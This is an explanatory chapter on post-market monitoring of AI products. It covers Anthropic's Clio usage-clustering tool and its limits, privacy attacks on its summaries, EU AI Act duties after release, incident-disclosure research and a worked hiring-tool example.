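A conformity assessment describes a product on one date, but customers keep finding new uses for the product afterwards. According to MIT's *Incident overview*, only 2% of reported AI incidents happened before deployment, partly because the public rarely hears about products that nobody outside the company has used. Post-market monitoring, the provider's collection and review of experience with a released product, is meant to catch new uses before they do much harm. The main difficulty is that a provider usually sees only some of what people do with its product.

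### How Clio sorts conversations

People send millions of messages a day to Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Staff can't read them all, and many users wouldn't want them to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that has Claude sort the conversations:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
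2. A program converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups answers with similar numbers.
3. Claude reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
4. The program arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics to thousands of narrow ones.
5. Staff browse the groups on a map, which they can colour by features such as language or how fast a group is growing.

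Before anyone sees the results, the program also drops groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a language model removes any group whose summary still contains private information. When Anthropic checked this on 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final groups.

This method works well for detecting unplanned uses because nobody has to think of the use first. If people ask an assistant to rank CVs in 0.1% of conversations, a sample of a million would probably contain enough of these to form a group with a title like "Rank job applicants from their CVs". Analysing that sample would cost about $490 at the published rate of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations.

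Clio's size estimates are less reliable for small groups. In a test on 19,476 invented chats, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad topic, compared with 5% for guessing. If it misplaced the other 6% at the same rate in a million conversations, and the errors were spread evenly over 20 topics, each topic would gain about 3,000 conversations that belong elsewhere. A topic with 1,000 real conversations would then consist mostly of mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues treat the results as leads to investigate, and Anthropic does not ban accounts based on a group alone.

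Some of those leads were good. Clio revealed many accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so checking conversations individually would not have exposed the network. Anthropic also ran Clio after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, because staff knew they could not have predicted every risk. Another run showed that the company's safety filters often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, possibly because CVs contain so much personal information.

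In 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups design their own studies with it, each on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a Stanford group found people delegating consequential tasks, those that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly do such tasks themselves. An assessor who relied on that research would have underestimated the harm a wrong answer could do.

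### What usage records leave out

Clio's results depend on the wording of the questions. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial. A provider looking for hazards could easily make this mistake and conclude that its product is failing in every conversation. The appendix recommends always allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading groups. Such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations behind a group.

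Conversations also don't show what happens next. Someone who asks an assistant to compare two CVs could be a student practising or an employer about to reject one of the applicants. Because Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

The largest gap concerns business customers, whom Anthropic left out of both the published Clio results and the 2026 pilot. It runs the tool on some business traffic for safety investigations, but not on traffic from organisations whose contracts forbid it to keep their data. A provider may therefore know very little about companies that use its assistant to rank job applicants' CVs, even if it knows a great deal about people who ask for help with their own.

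Once a company publishes a model for anyone to run on their own computers, it can count downloads but can't directly observe how people use the model or recall the copies. It can still learn about some uses by looking at the modified versions people publish, reading user forums, and asking companies that build products on the model what their customers do with it. These sources mostly reveal uses that people are willing to discuss, so they will miss an employer that secretly uses the model to score its staff. Because the provider may be unable to detect or stop a harmful use after release, it has to do more of its assessment beforehand.

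When a product runs on a customer's own servers, the provider can require usage reports in the contract. The customer might send monthly totals, such as the number of scores exported, without sending any applications. Totals can't show why someone exported a list, but a sudden rise gives the provider a reason to call the customer.

### Complaints, customers and outside researchers

Support requests are often the earliest sign of a new use, because people ask for help with whatever they are trying to do. For example, a warehouse manager might ask how to upload 100 old applications, revealing a plan that an error log would not explain. Support staff usually want to solve the problem and close the request, so the provider should give them a box to tick for "use we don't recognise" and have someone read those requests every week. But support requests come from users, and a rejected applicant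 has no login and probably doesn't know the provider's name. The provider therefore also needs a public address for complaints, and should ask its customers to give applicants that address.

Customers who deploy a product can see how it fits into their work, so they are a good source of information about changes such as a new shift system or a connected AI agent. But they are unlikely to report misuse that benefits them. A firm that saves money by rejecting everyone who scores below 40, for example, has little reason to report the practice.

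Incident reports, including those in public databases, cover only harm that somebody has noticed and linked to the product, so a provider that waits for one will usually reopen the assessment late.

Outside researchers look for problems the provider has no wish to find, and they can reach people who would never contact it, but they often lack data. Anthropic's pilot is one way to give them data without handing over conversations, and its contracts let them publish unfavourable findings. However, the pilot excluded business customers, and Anthropic chose groups it already had relationships with. Researchers could test a hiring tool without access to anyone's records by submitting matched pairs of invented applications, one with an employment gap due to illness and one without.

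### Privacy and monitoring

People tell chatbots things they might not tell a doctor, and a provider that analyses those conversations can expose what they said. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested this risk on a local copy of Clio with synthetic medical chats. An attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the chats, and almost all of the attack's confident answers were correct. An automatic privacy check like the one in Clio failed to detect major leaks.

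Anthropic hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the data from its pilot. They could not identify any user in two weeks. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker, particularly now that outside researchers are involved. Anthropic considers this type of attack possible but too difficult in practice to be worth the reward.

The two results are compatible because the audit covered data from a real release, while the attack was run on a copy of the system under conditions that favoured the attacker. The attack also succeeded less often when more chats were analysed. Even so, 65% is far too high for a provider to call such summaries anonymous without qualification. The provider could keep groups on health and similar subjects internal and publish only large groups on other subjects.

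Larger minimum groups would protect privacy better but make new uses harder to find. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations and 12 managers have begun using an assistant to choose staff for redundancy. If they have had fewer than 50 conversations in total, the program would drop the group, even though the provider most needs to know about these conversations. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check used in its published studies, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

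Monitoring conversations seems justified if the provider starts with grouped data, looks at individual accounts only for a reason it has written down beforehand, records who looked, and tells users that it does this. Some critics would prefer that providers did not analyse conversations at all. That would protect people from a curious employee or a leak, but not from harm caused by the product. In early 2025 OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress, and this did not make users in crisis any safer.

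Providers of many products can detect new uses with much less data than a chatbot provider needs. The provider of the ranking tool can learn most of what it needs from counts of rejected forms, exports and logins, without keeping any CVs.

### Duties after release

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints isn't enough. They must follow a written plan that is part of the technical documentation. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems. The article mentions performance and compliance but not new purposes. However, Article 9 requires providers to evaluate any risks that the monitoring reveals, so the plan should cover new purposes too.

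Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

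For hiring tools, breaches of fundamental rights matter most. Dismissing someone because of a score that penalises past illness may be a serious incident even though nobody is injured.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably contributed to an incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A team should therefore save a copy of the faulty version before fixing it.

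These reports have two weaknesses as a way of learning about new uses. They are made only after harm has occurred, whereas *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. If a manager tries to score 100 employees and fails, no serious incident has occurred, but the provider should want to know about the attempt. The reports also go to authorities and not to the public, as *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out, so one provider's report doesn't necessarily warn the others.

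Incident reporting under the Act is also largely untested. The first enforcement test came in October 2026, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), published the same month, argues that the Act required a report of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but may not cover future incidents.

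Under Article 26, deployers must use the system according to its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If they find a serious incident, they must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk, they must suspend the system and report it.

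That last duty covers only risks from following the instructions, so a firm that ignores them to score its own staff has broken the first duty but may have nothing to report until a serious incident occurs. The provider can partly close this gap with a contract that requires customers to report any use outside the instructions and protects them from cancellation if they promptly report their own mistakes. Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, so workers can at least ask whether anyone has used it to score them.

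Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, how they could be harmed, who oversees the system, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer must update the assessment when any of this changes, and must notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

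This assessment is useful for unplanned settings because it concerns one workplace, which the provider may never have seen. A city that hires staff for its own warehouse would have to do the assessment, but most warehouse firms are ordinary private companies and don't have to. The provider could ask all its customers to fill in a one-page version, then compare their answers with its own purpose statement.

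### Whether organisations learn from incidents

Monitoring helps only if somebody changes something as a result. Companies' reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe risks that matter to investors, and Allmendinger and colleagues looked there for evidence of such changes. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after. The researchers used language models to sort incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk, and checked samples by hand.

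In half of the cases (950), the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident. In 845 cases it disclosed the risk both times, and in 99 only afterwards. Only 23 incidents (about 1%) led to a revision that mentioned the technology, product or harm involved. Companies themselves reported 33 incidents.

Companies now disclose more types of AI risk. The share of incidents involving a type of risk the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies' own incidents seem to have prompted little of this disclosure. Companies began disclosing a new type of risk 972 times, and only 6% of these disclosures came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Most came after ChatGPT's release, when many companies started writing about AI risks at about the same time.

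Filings are an imperfect measure of learning because companies write them for investors. A company as large as Amazon can injure a warehouse worker without affecting its share price, and it can fix the cause without mentioning the fix in a filing. The self-driving car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after a 2023 accident. Allmendinger and colleagues note that such changes followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not disclosure.

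The measure can also overcount disclosures. Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosing the risk that its Bing chatbot would make things up. That sentence is so general that it could apply to almost any incident, and it would not help an engineer prevent one. The 1% figure suggests that companies' public risk descriptions rarely reflect particular events, but the 50% figure probably doesn't show that companies ignored half of their incidents.

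The study does not report how many incidents involved a product's intended purpose and how many involved misuse, which would help in assessing unplanned uses. Its appendix includes instructions for labelling each incident this way, and the researchers have published their data, so someone else could count them. The paper does report that 43% of all 9,001 incidents belong to the category "malicious actors and misuse", but this category covers things like fraud and weapons and would not include a manager who uses a hiring tool for redundancies.

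Developers of the most capable models have written plans for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these plans against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their plans concentrate on known risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

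The review assessed what the companies promise in writing, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic, for example, had used Clio to look for unexpected risks well before the review. The review's criterion for unknown risks also concerned open-ended testing, in which experts try to discover new dangers, and not specifically monitoring after release. Still, a written commitment matters when a search is expensive and a deadline is near, because a company that never promised to look for new risks can stop looking without anyone outside noticing.

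### What should reopen an assessment

A provider should decide in advance which findings will lead it to reopen its assessment. Otherwise each new use will seem like a small exception, and reopening the assessment will seem like an overreaction while the product is selling well.

The obvious trigger is a new kind of use that exceeds a set share of sessions. The share has to suit the size of the sample. Suppose recruiters log in to the invented ranking tool 40,000 times a year, and in 600 randomly chosen sessions each quarter the software asks what the list is for. If a new use makes up 0.5% of sessions, the sample will include it at least once in about 95% of quarters. But if the provider waits until it has seen the use three times, it will react in only about 58% of quarters. It makes sense to call the customer after the first case and reopen the assessment after the third. (The same answers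 can update the Good-Turing estimate of uses not yet seen.)

A minimum share of sessions is a bad trigger for reopening the assessment when a use could cause severe harm. Suppose three firms a year use the tool to choose staff for redundancy, each in a single session. The four samples together cover 6% of the year's sessions, so the chance that they include any of the three is about one in six. Even if they do include one, the manager may not answer honestly. For uses like this, one case has to be enough to reopen the assessment, and the provider needs other signals, such as rejected forms.

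The provider's triggers could look like this (all the thresholds are invented):

| Finding | Threshold | First step | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | One suspected case | Save the version and logs, then pause the tool at that firm | Same day |
| Scoring of current staff | One report, or 20 forms over 90 days old from one account in a day | Call the firm, and suspend its access if it confirms | 2 working days |
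| New kind of use | One of 600 sampled sessions | Ask the customer who is affected and how | 10 working days |
| New kind of use | Three of 600 sessions, or three firms | Reopen the assessment | 30 days |
| New language | The language check rejects 1% of a firm's forms in a month | Ask where the applications come from | 10 working days |
| Unequal ranking | People with a year's gap in their CV reach the top half less than 90% as often as others | Stop new sales and repeat the tests | 10 working days |
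| Harm from a similar product | One serious case in public records | Check whether the same conditions exist here | 30 days |

The trigger for unequal ranking is less precise than the criterion in the risk management file. That criterion compares only people who would have stayed for six months, but after release nobody knows how long rejected applicants would have stayed. The trigger therefore compares all applicants, so a result below 90% is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a fault.

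### Who decides, and how fast

The people who can reopen an assessment should not need permission from anyone whose bonus depends on sales. Many developers of advanced AI have not established this even in writing. Stelling and colleagues found that the median score across 12 companies was 0% for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

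In the ranking tool's file, A. Novak, the head of product, owns the redundancy risk and L. Brandt, from the legal team, checks it. Either can pause the tool or reopen the assessment alone, but closing it again requires both signatures and a written reason. The stricter rule for closing is sensible because an unnecessary review takes only a few days of work.

At 200,000 applications a year, the tool scores about 3,850 a week. A fault that affects 0.5% of them harms about 19 people a week, so waiting for a monthly meeting to decide what to do could harm nearly 80 more. The provider should first limit the harm, for example by pausing one function, and then find out what happened. A pause can also hurt people if applicants wait weeks for an answer, so the firm needs a way to process applications by hand.

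When a team reopens an assessment, it revisits only the rows of the hazard log that the finding affects, updates the estimates and checks whether the controls still work. It should record the result even if nothing needs to change. If it changes the product, it must also check whether the change is a substantial modification.

Suppose that in May 2028 the error log shows 34 rejected forms from one account in one evening. Brandt calls the firm the next morning. The HR manager says the company is planning job cuts and the tool "didn't work" for the old applications, so the firm had started retyping them. Brandt suspends the firm's access. A search of the support requests then finds two other customers who have asked how to refresh an old form. Neither request had reached the product team.

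Nobody has lost a job yet, so there is probably no serious incident to report. But the original estimate assumed that managers would try no harder than the testers had, which is clearly wrong. The team reopens the row, raises the estimate and asks new testers to retype applications. They get scores in 31 of 50 attempts, and the limit is two. Novak wants to add a warning, but Brandt refuses to sign because the manager had already ignored one. So the provider instead replaces the scores with a reading order that customers can't export.
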